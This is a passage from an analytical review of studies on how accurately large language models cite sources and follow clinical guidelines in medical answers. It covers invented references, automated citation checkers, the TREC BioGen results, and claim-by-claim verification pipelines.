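A reader who clicks a link and lands on a real journal page knows only that the source exists. Finding the sentence that supports the claim takes longer and may require a subscription. Peng and Feng suggest that when checking is this laborious, a visible citation can work as a "stopping cue", so that the reader takes the link as proof and looks no further. A real link could then make an unsupported claim more convincing than no link at all. Peng and Feng have not tested this idea, but it fits the findings of *Exploring the Role of Large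 Language Models in Primary Care*, an interview study in the United States and the Netherlands, in which some doctors said that checking a model's references gave them a sense of security. One described looking at which sources the tool had used, which tests the sources' reputation but would not catch a misquoted guideline.

### Invented references

For *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, Seifi and Seyfi (2026) asked each of three models in March 2026 for ten references on each of ten topics in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries or strokes. They switched web search off and told the models not to make anything up. Two specialists then looked up all 300 references.

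| Model | References with any error | Invented references |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23% | 8% |
| GPT-5.3 | 69% | 27% |
| Grok-4 | 73% | 50% |

Overall, 28.3% of the references did not exist. The specialists' agreement (kappa 0.91) was far higher than for most ratings of answer quality, because they could look up whether a reference existed. Of the invented references, 54% lacked an identifier (a DOI or PubMed number), compared with 26% of the others, but three invented references had an identifier that worked. The rates also varied widely by topic. Grok-4 invented none of its ten references on raised pressure in the skull and nine of ten on the after-effects of bleeding around the brain.

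Few people who want references use a chatbot without web search, since most products offer it. Sidhu, Selvamogan and Boddy (2026), in *Trust, truth and transparency*, collected 1,249 references from nine chatbots that answered common questions about surgery in August 2025. Five chatbots invented none, while 34% of Grok 3's references were fake or irrelevant. Grok 4 had no fakes among about 180 references, although it made up half its references in the test from memory. The most likely reason is that it was searching the web this time, though the task was also easier because any web page could count as a source.

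The same researchers scored source quality from 1 to 5. Grok 3's real references averaged 4.28. ChatGPT-5 invented only about 2% of its references, but its real ones averaged 2.39, partly because it cited Wikipedia 11 times in six answers. A model that rarely invents references can therefore still cite poor ones. Neither audit checked whether the sources supported the claims.

In *Prompt matters*, Warren, Edmonds and colleagues (2024) asked four chatbots about Peyronie's disease, which causes a curved penis, and checked both the existence and the content of the cited sources. Two reviewers sorted every citation into one of four groups.

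| | Information present | Information absent |
|---|---|---|
| Source is real and as cited | 108 | 28 |
| Source is not as cited | 16 | 101 |

The counts add up to 253, although the paper gives a total of 254. The 16 citations in the lower left linked to a different source from the one named, but the information was there. Of the 136 real sources, 28 (about one in five) did not contain the information, but an audit that only looked up the references would have passed them.

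Three urology residents gave the answers to these prompts an average of 4.6 out of 5 on DISCERN, a questionnaire about the quality of written health information. One of its questions is whether the text makes its sources clear, so invented references may have raised the score. The paper's abstract reports that 42.5% of citations were appropriate alongside an accuracy score of 5.5 out of 6, but that score is for a different set of answers, about preparing for surgery. The chatbots date from 2023 and 2024, so the rate at which they invented references is out of date. The four-way scheme is still useful because it separates fake sources from real ones that don't contain the claim.

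### SourceCheckup

Checking citations by hand is slow, so Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) automated it with a pipeline called SourceCheckup, described in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*. They tested seven models on 800 questions, which produced 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Members of the team had explained the method in Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024), when an earlier version covered five models and 1,200 questions.

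1. The pipeline generates questions based on Mayo Clinic pages for patients, UpToDate articles for doctors and posts on r/AskDocs.
2. The model under test answers each question and lists its sources.
3. The pipeline splits the answer into individual statements.
4. GPT-4, acting as the verifier, compares each statement with the sources. A statement passes if at least one source anywhere in the answer supports it.
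5. An answer counts as fully supported only if every statement passes.

Step 4 is lenient because a statement can pass even if the citation next to it is wrong. The model also picks the sources the verifier will use, which it can't do when researchers check answers against a fixed guideline.

Even so, between 50% and 90% of the answers were not fully supported, depending on the model. GPT-4o with web search was near the better end of that range, but about 30% of its statements were unsupported and nearly half its answers were not fully supported. Models without search did much worse in the 2024 version. Four of the five invented a significant share of their web addresses, and only about 10% of the answers from Google's Gemini Pro were fully supported. Web search fixed the dead links, but many statements were still unsupported.

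Unless most of GPT-4o's answers were very short, its unsupported statements must have been concentrated in certain answers. About half of its answers were fully supported, even though 30% of its statements were not. If those unsupported statements had been spread at random, an answer with five statements would be fully supported only 17% of the time.

When GPT-4 used web search, its cited sources fully supported only 30% of its answers to questions based on Reddit posts, its worst result among the three groups of questions. Wu and colleagues point out that these questions are the most like those patients ask. The comparison is a little unfair, though, because there may be no web page that answers a question based on a Reddit post, while a question based on a Mayo Clinic page has at least one.

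The team's two published examples show different faults. In one, GPT-4 wrote that the criteria for gambling addiction apply equally to everyone, and cited a source that concluded the opposite. In the other, it recommended a first shock of 360 joules from a monophasic defibrillator, which sends current one way, but the source discussed only biphasic machines, which send it both ways. Resuscitation guidelines have long recommended 360 joules for monophasic machines, so the second statement is unsupported but probably correct.

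Physicians reviewed hundreds of statements and sources to validate GPT-4 as the verifier. GPT-4 agreed with the physicians' consensus more often than the physicians agreed with one another. This makes it a reasonable stand-in for a doctor, but doesn't show that it was as accurate as one, because it is easier to agree with a consensus than with an individual. For example, if each doctor is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, two doctors will agree on 82% of cases. A verifier that is right only 85% of the time will agree with the majority verdict of three such doctors on 83%.

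SourceCheckup measures whether links work, whether sources support individual statements, and whether they support every statement in an answer. It does not rate how good the answers seem, so it can estimate the share of all answers that contain an unsupported claim (1 − s), but not the share among top-rated answers (u).

### Usefulness and citation accuracy in search engines

An older audit collected both quality ratings and citation checks for the same answers, although the raters were lay people and the topics were general. In early 2023, Liu, Zhang and Liang put 1,450 queries to each of four search engines that wrote answers with citations (*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, 2023). Crowdworkers rated how fluent and useful each answer was before they checked its citations.

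The researchers defined two measures of citation quality. Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. If an answer has three statements and only one citation, which fully supports the statement it is attached to, its recall is 33% and its precision is 100%.

| Search engine | Usefulness (1–5) | Citation recall | Citation precision |
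|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 4.34 | 58.7% | 89.5% |
| NeevaAI | 4.48 | 67.6% | 72.0% |
| perplexity.ai | 4.56 | 68.7% | 72.7% |
| YouChat | 4.62 | 11.1% | 63.6% |

The answers scored an average of 4.50 for usefulness, but citations fully supported only 51.5% of statements. YouChat scored highest for usefulness even though its citations supported just one statement in nine.

Liu and colleagues report a correlation of −0.96 between usefulness and precision, and conclude that answers that seem more helpful often have worse citations. The four pairs of averages in the table are enough to reproduce this correlation, so, like the correlation across eight sources in the textbook study, it can't show how individual answers compare. Using recall instead of precision gives a correlation of only about −0.5.

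The raters also may not have been misled. The researchers' explanation is that some engines copied closely from the pages they cited. Copied text nearly always matches its source, but it may not answer the question. For example, when asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied accurate passages about biological evolution, which raters rightly found unhelpful.

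The team released its annotations, so anyone could approximate u by counting how many answers rated 5 for usefulness contained an unsupported statement. That would be much more informative than the correlation. All four products have since changed greatly or disappeared, so the audit is now useful mainly for its design.

### The TREC BioGen tracks

Later researchers applied these measures to medicine. *DocLens* (2023), for example, uses citation recall and precision to evaluate generated medical text. The richest recent data come from BioGen, a track of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC). Teams run their systems on a shared set of medical questions, and the systems must cite abstracts from PubMed, the main index of medical research, in their answers. A run is one system's complete set of answers.

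In *Overview of TREC 2024 Biomedical Generative Retrieval (BioGen) Track*, Gupta, Demner-Fushman and colleagues (2024) describe how assessors judge whether an answer at least partly addresses the question and classify each assertion in it as required, borderline, unnecessary or inappropriate. The assessors also read every cited abstract and give it one of four labels. In the invented examples below, a system has written "Start velmorane at 5 mg in severe kidney disease."

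| Label | What the cited abstract might contain |
|---|---|
| Supports | A recommendation to start at 5 mg in severe kidney disease |
| Contradicts | A finding that these patients need the full 10 mg |
| Neutral | A study of velmorane in kidney disease that gives no dose |
| Not relevant | A study of a different drug for migraine |

Assessors see only abstracts, so they rate a claim "neutral" if it appears in the body of a paper but not in its abstract. This makes support look somewhat lower than it is.

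The labels also leave room for judgement. TREC BioGen's *Guidelines for Evaluating the Answers and References Generated by LLMs* include an answer stating that pain after hip replacement falls consistently in the first week as patients become more mobile. The guidelines use an abstract as an example of "contradicts" because it reports that pain rose for three days after the first week, probably because of more extensive physiotherapy. This finding conflicts with the idea that more movement brings less pain, but it concerns a different period, so a strict assessor could label the abstract neutral.

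In 2024, most runs had over 90% of their answers accepted. One team's run had all 65 accepted, although only 5% of its sentences had a supporting citation. GPT-4o wrote the text, and it could evidently write acceptable answers whether or not the citations supported them.

The 2025 results follow the same pattern. *Overview of TREC 2025 Biomedical Generative Retrieval (BioGen) Track* (Gupta, Demner-Fushman and colleagues, 2026) gives complete expert assessments for 17 runs on 30 questions from members of the public. An automatic judge, Llama 3.3, also checked the citations.

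| Run | Acceptable answers | Sentences with a supporting citation: experts | Same, automatic judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAmsterdam, Llama 70B | 100% | 87.6% | 98.8% |
| hltcoe-rerank, GPT-5 | 100% | 74.7% | 97.0% |
| UDInfo | 100% | 53.1% | 66.3% |
| uniud run 1, Llama 3.1 8B | 96.7% | 32.9% | 75.6% |
| Average of all 17 runs | 95.7% | 64.0% | 83.9% |

In nine of the 17 runs, all answers were judged acceptable, but the share of sentences with a supporting citation ranged from 53% to 88% across those nine. A perfect acceptability score is therefore a poor guide to how well citations support the answers. Acceptability is also a lenient standard, since an answer only has to partly address the question, and it is not the same as a top rating for plausibility.

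Across all 17 runs, the share of acceptable answers correlates positively with the share of citations that support their sentence (about +0.45), whereas the search engines showed an inverse relationship. I wouldn't read much into the positive sign, because there are so few runs and most are near 100% for acceptability. But it is a reason to doubt that useful answers generally have worse citations.

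### Lenient automatic judges

The automatic judge gave all 17 runs a higher score than the experts did. Part of the gap in the table could come from differences in which sentences each method counted. But the gap is just as clear for individual citations, where that problem shouldn't arise. Averaged over the runs, experts found that 63% of citations supported their sentence, and the judge found that 89% did. Of every 100 citations, the experts therefore rejected about 37 and the judge about 11, so the judge accepted at least 26 of the 37 that the experts rejected.

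The automatic judge was much better at comparing systems. Its scores for the share of supported sentences correlate at about 0.86 with the experts' scores. An automatic judge can therefore rank systems in roughly the right order and still greatly overstate how well each one supports its answers. *MedCite* (2025), which presents a method for adding citations to medical answers, reports that its automatic evaluation correlates well with doctors' judgements, but that evaluation could still consistently overstate support. In the final round of the 2025 track, several runs scored above 98% for supported sentences, but only the automatic judge assessed them, so those scores may also be too high.

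SourceCheckup used a different model as its verifier, so its figures may not have this problem. Ruling it out requires a validation study that reports separately how many unsupported statements the verifier passed and how many supported ones it rejected, because an overall agreement rate combines the two.

### Adequacy, and a test of tools for doctors

SourceCheckup and the BioGen citation labels assess only whether the cited sources support the answer. A system can pass either check by citing one small study that agrees with its answer and ignoring five larger ones that don't. In a separate task in the 2025 BioGen track, systems had to find abstracts that contradict a given sentence. The best precision in the expert assessment was 8.3%, so only about one in twelve of the abstracts that the system offered as contradictory actually were. Some of the sentences were hard to contradict, such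 as one saying that cannabidiol is a chemical found in cannabis, so the low figure partly reflects the test. Still, readers can't yet rely on these systems to find the evidence against an answer.

In *Introducing Answered with Evidence*, Baldwin, Dinh and colleagues (2025) compared three medical search systems on thousands of questions from physicians. The two that searched PubMed gave evidence-supported answers to about 44% of the questions. Alexandria, which draws on new observational studies, did so for about 50%. Together the systems covered over 70%, so the two kinds of source often supported answers to different questions.

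All five researchers work at Atropos Health, the company that makes Alexandria, and they devised the framework for scoring the answers. The results may be right, but a six-point lead for the company's own product needs confirmation by independent researchers. The percentages are shares of questions that received a supported answer, so they aren't comparable with SourceCheckup's share of supported statements.

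Checking a statement against its cited source also does not show how strong the evidence is. An observational study can fully support a statement about how patients on a drug fared, but it is weaker grounds for prescribing the drug than a randomized trial, because the patients who received the drug may already have been different from those who did not.

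## Checking answers claim by claim against clinical guidelines

Researchers can check a model's answers against a source fixed in advance, rather than relying on references the model chooses. Clinical guidelines suit this because they give much of their advice as separate recommendations and exact thresholds. The method of splitting a long answer into small claims and checking each one comes mainly from two papers. In *FActScore* (2023), Min, Krishna and colleagues checked biographies against Wikipedia. *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024) describes SAFE, a program that checks each claim with Google searches.

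Two medical studies have added a step to rewrite claims that fail the check against guidelines. Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, tested this on questions about cancer and neurology. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, used a similar procedure in cardiology and then audited every claim the verifier rejected.

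### How the procedure works

Suppose the velmorane passage is part of a guideline, and a doctor asks how to start the drug.

1. **Generate.** A language model writes the answer, including the false statement that the starting dose is the same in severe kidney disease.
2. **Split.** A model breaks the answer into claims. "Start velmorane at 10 mg once a day" becomes one claim about the dose and another about how often to take it.
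3. **Retrieve.** For each claim, a search program finds the guideline passages closest to it in meaning, usually five to seven of them.
4. **Judge.** A verifier compares the claim with those passages. In the cardiology study it labels the claim supported, refuted (contradicted) or unverifiable.
5. **Rewrite.** A model corrects the refuted claims, so the answer now gives 5 mg for severe kidney disease.
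6. **Check again.** The pipeline repeats the check until the verifier refutes nothing, or stops after three rounds.

The cardiology pipeline rewrites only refuted claims, so an answer can pass with unsupported claims in it. For example, the corrected answer would still contain the false claim about grapefruit juice, because that claim is unverifiable.

Each step can also introduce errors. If the splitter shortens "start at 5 mg in severe kidney disease" to "start at 5 mg", the verifier may refute the claim because the usual dose is 10 mg. A failed search can also lead to a wrong verdict, as the planted-error experiments showed.

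A verifier needs precise instructions so that plausibility doesn't affect its verdicts. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) includes good instructions for comparing claims with a summary by the patient's own clinician. The verifier must not use outside knowledge, and it must answer "not addressed" when the summary doesn't mention a claim, even if the claim is plausible. It must also check that the claim and the summary express the same degree of certainty. If the summary raises pneumonia only as a possibility, a claim that the patient has pneumonia is "contradicted".

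Even good instructions leave some verdicts open to dispute. Min and colleagues score an answer by the share of its claims that the source supports. They assume that nobody could reasonably disagree about support, that all claims matter equally, and that the source never conflicts with itself. They chose biographies because these assumptions hold fairly well there. In medicine, however, a wrong dose matters far more than a wrong publication date. Joseph, Chen and colleagues also argue in *Decide less, communicate more* that verdicts on medical claims are inherently subjective and that the claims are often underspecified. For example, "Velmorane is safe" leaves out the dose and the patient.

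### Results for cancer and neurology

Vladika and colleagues asked GPT-4o 215 questions and gave it guideline passages before it wrote each answer. GPT-4o also split the answers into claims, with a median of seven per answer, and judged each claim true or false, the only labels available. It did the rewriting as well. Medically trained members of the team then checked the verdicts.

In the table, sensitivity is the share of faulty claims that the verifier flagged, specificity is the share of sound claims that it passed, and precision is the share of its flags that were right.

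| | Prostate cancer (validation) | Prostate and breast cancer (test) | Tumour board cases | Neurology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 50 | 60 | 40 | 65 |
| Claims | 428 | 404 | 519 | 474 |
| Sensitivity | 78% | 47% | 46% | 52% |
| Specificity | 96% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Precision | 66% | 100% | 85% | 86% |
| Hallucinations detected | 50% | 38% | 25% | 0% |
| Answers improved | 20% | 10% | 50% | 7.7% |
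| Answers made worse | 8% | 0% | 7.5% | 3% |

The results in the first column are probably too favourable, because the researchers used those questions to choose their prompts. On the other three question sets, the verifier flagged about half of the faulty claims and few of the sound ones.

The abstract reports a hallucination detection rate of up to 80%, well above any in this table. That figure matches the result for a different model, Google's MedGemma 27B, on the prostate cancer questions. The abstract also reports improvement in up to 50% of answers, which is GPT-4o's result on the tumour board cases, where it detected only 25% of hallucinations. No single system achieved both headline results. In an earlier version of the paper, Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2025) gave a detection rate of 50%, the same as GPT-4o's result on the prostate cancer questions.

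All of these detection rates are based on only a few claims. The researchers define hallucinations as factually incorrect statements that contradict established knowledge, and they count inaccuracies, missing information and missing context separately. Hallucinations made up 2% of the 404 claims in the test set, or about eight, and catching three of eight would give the published 38%. In neurology the hallucination rate rounds to zero, so the 0% detection rate can reflect no more than one or two missed claims. Sensitivity covers all four kinds of fault, so it is the more stable figure.

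The human verdicts also have limits. Four physicians, all co-authors, rated the test set, and a fifth settled ties. All four agreed in 85% of cases, but kappa was only 0.16. The researchers attribute the low kappa to the large majority of correct verdicts, but it still leaves little evidence that the physicians recognized the same mistakes. For the tumour board cases, which showed the largest improvement, one person did the rating, supervised by the doctor who had written the prompts.

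The tumour board answers also contained about 13 claims each, roughly twice as many as the test answers, so there were more chances for at least one useful correction. These cases came from real patients and had no ready-made answer in the guidelines.

The researchers also ran the pipeline on AMEGA, a benchmark that scores answers to 135 questions against 1,337 criteria taken from guidelines. Claim checking raised GPT-4o's score from 25.4 to 26.5, while self-refine, a simpler method in which the model criticizes and rewrites its own answer, raised it to 28.3. The difference may arise because claim checking works only on statements already in the answer, whereas a general rewrite can add missing advice that earns points. For the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, claim checking added 4.4 points and self-refine added 0.8, perhaps because a weak model is poor at criticizing its own answers.

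*Atomic Fact-Checking Increases Clinician Trust in Large Language Model Recommendations* (Adams, Marx and colleagues, 2026), a randomized trial with 356 clinicians, found that this kind of checking raised trust in cancer treatment advice from 26.9% to 66.5%. The higher trust would be a problem if the verifier had missed half of the faulty claims, because those claims would reach clinicians in an answer that appeared to have passed a check.

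### An audit of the verifier in cardiology

Most studies of these pipelines assume the verifier's output is correct. Masimov and colleagues tested that assumption with 160 questions on four European Society of Cardiology (ESC) guidelines published between 2021 and 2025. A language model drafted the questions, 100 of them about patients from published case reports. An internist reviewed all 160 and corrected 40.

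GPT-5.4 answered from memory in six or seven sentences. It was told to be specific and not to hedge, so it had little room to abstain when unsure. GPT-4.1-mini, a much cheaper model, split the answers into claims and judged each one. The researchers checked each answer with four versions of the guideline search and repeated the experiment three times, which produced 1,920 final answers from 480 initial ones.

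In the first round of checking, the verifier refuted 606 claim instances. These came from 160 distinct claims, since the same claim could appear up to 12 times, once for each search and run. The researchers went through them all by hand.

| Result of the audit | Instances | Distinct claims |
|---|---|---|
| True hallucination: the guideline contradicts the claim | 284 | 59 |
| Verifier error: the claim is consistent with the guideline | 235 | 75 |
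| Cross-source: correct by another source, and not contradicted by the guideline | 50 | 18 |
| Version mismatch: the claim follows a different edition | 37 | 8 |

Only 47% of the flags were true hallucinations (44.7% to 50.6% across the four searches). Counting every flag as a hallucination would have given about twice as many as the audit confirmed.

The precision depends on how one treats the other categories. Claims that follow an old edition do conflict with the supplied source, and counting them as correct flags raises precision to 53%. The 235 verifier errors are also less certain than the 284 hallucinations, because the internist confirmed only the hallucinations. When GPT-5.4 judged those 235 claims using the same passages, it also refuted 113 of them. If the audit was wrong about all 113, precision would still be only 66% by the study's own definition.

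The best of the four searches looked only in the guideline section the researchers had used to generate the question. It had the highest precision and found 47 of the 59 confirmed errors, compared with 42 or 43 for the others. Software in a clinic would first have to identify the relevant section, unless the doctor chose it.

### Missed errors and disagreement between verifiers

In a single run, the verifier flagged 35.6–41.2% of the 59 confirmed errors, depending on the search. Across three runs it flagged 71–80% of them, so Masimov and colleagues recommend running the pipeline three times when catching errors is important.

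That advice may be too optimistic. GPT-5.4 wrote a new initial answer for each run, and the verifier could flag only the errors in that answer. Low recall in one run therefore reflects both errors the verifier missed and errors that run's answer didn't contain. Three runs find more errors partly because three answers contain more errors to find. A doctor reads only one answer, so the useful test would be to run the verifier three times on the same answer.

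Another problem has the opposite effect and makes recall look better than it was. The denominator includes only the 59 errors that at least one of the checks flagged, so it leaves out any errors that every check missed.

The researchers also used GPT-5.4 as a second verifier on all 606 flagged instances and on 300 claims that the first verifier had labelled supported. The two models gave the same verdict 74.2% of the time (kappa 0.505), but this doesn't show how well either model's verdicts match a doctor's. GPT-5.4 had also written the answers, so it could repeat its own mistakes when judging them.

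Flagged claims make up two-thirds of this sample but are rare in practice. Weighting the sample to match the study's totals for flagged and accepted claims raises raw agreement to about 95%, because both models pass most claims. Kappa stays at about 0.48, so oversampling flagged claims does not explain the moderate agreement.

A second verifier can still be useful. If the pipeline had acted only on flags that both models supported, precision would have risen from 47% to 61%, but it would have missed 50 of the 284 true hallucinations. Disagreement between the models is also a good reason to have a person check the claim. The internist judged 3 of the 11 claims that only GPT-5.4 refuted to be wrong, compared with 2 of the 89 that it had not refuted.

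### Near misses

Most of the confirmed errors were close to the guideline's actual advice. In two-thirds of them, the answer gave a different threshold or changed the strength or logic of a recommendation.

| Type of error | Share of the 59 | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Numeric threshold | 42.4% | The answer gives the wrong cut-off, dose or limit |
| Strength or logic | 23.7% | "Should be considered" becomes "is recommended" |
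| Class or level | 13.6% | The answer gives the wrong official grade for a recommendation or its evidence |
| Population | 10.2% | The advice is right, but for a broader or narrower group of patients |
| Fabricated attribution | 10.2% | The answer cites a part of the guideline that doesn't contain the content |

The wording errors matter because guideline authors use these phrases to show how strong a recommendation is. In its atrial fibrillation guideline, the ESC (2024) reserves "is recommended" for Class I, where evidence or general agreement shows that a treatment is beneficial. It uses "should be considered" for Class IIa, where the evidence or expert opinion is mixed but leans in favour. Replacing "should be considered" with "is recommended" therefore presents a treatment that doctors should weigh up as one that they should normally give.

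One numerical error concerned atrial high-rate episodes, bursts of fast rhythm in the heart's upper chambers that a pacemaker or similar implant records. In two answers, GPT-5.4 put the threshold at 175 beats per minute or more, and the verifier accepted it both times. The 2024 definition, which *Linking To The 2024 ESC Guidelines On Atrial Fibrillation* reproduces, starts at 170, so the model's threshold would wrongly exclude an episode at 172.

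The model seems to have repeated an older value. *Atrial High-Rate Episodes and Subclinical Atrial Fibrillation*, an August 2024 review by Griffith Brookles, De Ponti and colleagues, gave the ESC threshold as above 175, and the new guideline replaced the 2020 edition that year. *Clinical- and Device-Related Factors Associated With Atrial High Rate Episodes*, from 2025, still calls 175 the most accepted threshold. A cardiologist could therefore reasonably find nothing wrong with the model's answer.

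This example also shows how hard it is to label errors consistently. The internist counted the 175 figure as an error, but in the audit of flagged claims, a value from an earlier edition could have been labeled a "version mismatch" rather than a hallucination.

Masimov and colleagues conclude that the model typically drifts from the right value rather than inventing claims. The evidence for drift is good, but the study could have missed invented claims on topics outside the guideline. If a model makes up a drug interaction that the guideline never mentions, the verifier should label it unverifiable, and neither review included claims with that label. The audit covered only refuted claims, and the internist's review of accepted claims drew only on those labelled supported.

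### Harm from rewriting

Rewriting corrected 38 of the 59 confirmed errors and weakened another eight into more defensible statements. But the verifier had also rejected 75 distinct claims that were consistent with the guideline, and rewriting turned 15 of those into errors.

The same thing could happen with velmorane. Suppose the answer correctly gives 5 mg for severe kidney disease, but the search returns only the sentence about the usual dose of 10 mg. The verifier refutes the claim, and the rewriting model changes the dose to 10 mg. The verifier then accepts the wrong dose because it matches the passage.

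Masimov and colleagues call a run "converged" when the verifier no longer refutes any claim. Between 85% and 95% of runs converged, depending on the search, but the velmorane example shows that a converged answer can still contain a mistake. Some claims also passed only because the model had made them vaguer. This happened to 11 of the 18 distinct claims that were correct according to another source but missing from the guideline.

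After the last round, the verifier still refuted 76 claims in the final answers. The audit found that 49 of these claims were wrong and the other 27 were correct. Rewriting had introduced 17 of the 49 errors (35%).

These results give reason to doubt a design choice in the cancer study. Vladika and colleagues added worked examples to the prompts, which raised sensitivity from 44% to 78% but lowered precision from 95% to 61%. They accepted the lower precision because the rewriting step could dismiss false alarms. This worked on three of their four question sets, but on the tumour board cases, rewriting made 17% of the wrongly flagged claims false. For MedGemma, the model with the 80% detection rate, the figure was 44%.

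A pipeline could avoid some of this damage by running a second verifier before rewriting claims. In the cardiology study, GPT-5.4 would not have flagged 45.5% of the 44 claim instances that rewriting harmed.

### From wrong claims to wrong answers

Masimov and colleagues report that the pipeline reduced genuine errors to 32 of the 1,920 final answers, or 1.7%. This figure counts only errors that the verifier was still refuting at the end, so it can't be the share of answers that contain an error. An answer with a wrong threshold that the verifier accepted, such as the 175 beats per minute, counts as clean.

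Rewriting may have added to these hidden errors. The researchers mention 44 cases where rewriting did harm, but only 17 such errors were among the claims still flagged at the end. Some of the others may be claims that rewriting made wrong and that then passed the next check.

The reported reduction in hallucinated content "by roughly an order of magnitude" compares 284 wrong claims before correction with 32 wrong answers afterwards. Those 32 answers contained 49 wrong claims, so the number of wrong claims fell from 284 to 49, a little less than sixfold. Both counts leave out everything the verifier accepted.

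The internist's review better shows what the verifier missed. The internist judged 100 accepted claims for clinical correctness without seeing the models' verdicts. GPT-5.4 had disputed 11 of the 300 supported claims, and the sample deliberately included all 11, so the researchers gave those claims less weight. They estimated that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 6.7%).

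A rate of 3.2% per claim means a much higher rate per answer. If an answer has n accepted claims, each with a chance q of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance that it contains at least one is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

The pipeline accepted 14,274 claims across the 1,920 answers, or about 7.4 per answer. If the error rate among accepted claims (q) is 3.2%, roughly 21% of answers would contain at least one error.

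The errors probably weren't independent, since one mistake about a guideline may make several details in an answer wrong. The 49 genuine errors still flagged at the end fell in 32 answers, or about 1.5 per affected answer. If the accepted errors clustered to the same degree, they would affect fewer answers than independent errors would.

| Share of accepted claims that are wrong | Answers with an error, if errors are independent | Answers with an error, if they cluster |
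|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (low end) | 5% | 3% |
| 3.2% (estimate) | 21% | 15% |
| 6.7% (high end) | 40% | 33% |

These percentages illustrate how claim errors add up and are not a measured result. The review relied on one internist, a co-author, and found only five wrong claims, two of which were the same mistake about 175 beats per minute. It sampled claims from the first round of checking, before any rewriting, but the 606 flags can have affected at most 606 answers, so at least 1,314 of the 1,920 had nothing to rewrite. If any of the claims that the verifier labelled unverifiable are false, the share of faulty answers would be higher.

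The review suggests that about 452 of the 14,274 accepted claims were wrong. The verifier caught 284 other wrong claims in the first round, so its estimated recall was roughly 39%, with a confidence interval of 23% to 75%.

Error rates per claim are hard to compare between studies because researchers split answers differently. Min and colleagues got an average of 26 to 41 claims from biographies of roughly 110 to 155 words, while the medical studies got about seven per answer. If an answer contains one mistake that affects only one claim, its error rate is 14% when it is split into seven claims but under 4% when it is split into 28.

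The formula can also be used to calculate how accurate the verifier must be to keep faulty answers to an acceptable rate. If errors are independent, at most about 0.7% of accepted claims can be wrong for 95% of answers with 7.4 accepted claims to be free of errors. That error rate is at the low end of the range consistent with the internist's review.

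## When an unsupported claim is still right

The claim about strokes in the velmorane answer is true, but it fails a strict source check because the passage doesn't mention it. Critics object that doctors constantly use knowledge that isn't in the document in front of them, and that a model shouldn't be penalized for doing the same.

### The Augnito study

*Beyond Literal Summarization*, which Augnito Research published in April 2026, makes this argument about clinical notes. A language model wrote notes from the transcripts of 100 consultations, with sections for the patient's account, the examination, the assessment and the plan. A judge model then checked each note's claims against the transcript under two sets of instructions. Under the strict set, it had to mark anything not directly stated in the conversation as hallucinated. Under the other, it had to accept any "medically reasonable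 inference" that a trained clinician would draw, and it also received reference entries on medical terms, diagnoses and drug names.

The average hallucination rate was 35.2% with the strict judge, 9.1% with the judge that accepts inferences, and 10.4% with human annotators. The researchers sort claims into five tiers and count only the last two as hallucinations.

| Tier | In the conversation | In the note | Verdict |
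|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Direct statement | "I have a headache" | Headache | Supported |
| 2. Paraphrase or drug name | Pain after every meal; Glucophage | Postprandial pain; metformin | Supported |
| 3. Inference | Burning pain in the upper abdomen, antacid use | Likely peptic ulcer disease | Supported |
| 4. Speculation | Nothing about bowel cancer | Family history of colorectal cancer | Hallucinated |
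| 5. Contradiction | Penicillin is the only allergy | Allergic to sulfonamides | Hallucinated |

The averages imply that annotators accepted at least about 70% of the claims that the strict judge flagged. That is a serious fault in the judge, but inference explains only part of it. The two judges disagree on ten of the 15 claims that the researchers list from one consultation, and five of those ten are paraphrases or drug names. For example, the strict judge rejected "nausea without emesis" because the patient had said "vomiting". Most source checks would accept that claim, since it follows from what the patient said. The real dispute is about the third tier, and the study doesn't report how much of the fall from 35.2% to 9.1% came from that tier.

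Augnito's business is clinical documentation software, such as Scribetech's *Augnito Ambient*, an app that helps clinicians document consultations. The company therefore benefits from a definition that makes AI-written notes look more accurate. The definition may still be right, but the company's interest in it is a reason to want independent confirmation.

### Reasonable claims can be false

The study compares only the average rates from the judge and the annotators, 9.1% and 10.4%, not their verdicts on each claim, so the close match is weaker evidence than it seems. If the notes contained 1,000 claims, the judge would have flagged 91 and the annotators 104. Those could be 195 different claims, in which case kappa would be about −0.11.

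Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the accepted claims were true. Asking whether a trained clinician would draw an inference measures its plausibility, so a convincing false claim can pass. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a judge model may also share the blind spots of the model that wrote the note, especially if they belong to the same family.

In the consultation that the Augnito researchers print in full, the patient says he smoked for about fifteen years but doesn't say how much. The note records a "15 pack-year history", which is right only if he smoked a pack a day. At two packs a day the figure would be 30, well above the 20 pack-years at which US guidance recommends lung cancer screening for many former smokers. The list of 15 claims omits this claim. It includes two hallucinations that both judges caught, the colorectal cancer and the sulfonamide allergy,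 but neither appears in the printed note.

The inference-accepting judge also passed "alert, in no acute distress" on the grounds that this is a standard summary for a patient with normal vital signs. The transcript contains no vital signs. The phrase may well be true, since the doctor could see the patient, but the judge had no evidence for it.

Standard phrases are risky because a model can write them whether or not the events they describe happened. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial note-drafting products on 142 recorded or scripted consultations. Two of the products reported physical examinations in telephone consultations. In one case, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't, and the note still had an examination section describing the rash.

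Plans raise a similar problem. The Augnito researchers say that a judge must reject any test the conversation doesn't mention. Yet they also count it as a mistake when the strict judge flags an order for HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, in a patient with classic symptoms of diabetes. Ordering the test may be appropriate, but if the doctor didn't order it, a note that lists it as ordered is false, and the next doctor may wait for a result that isn't coming.

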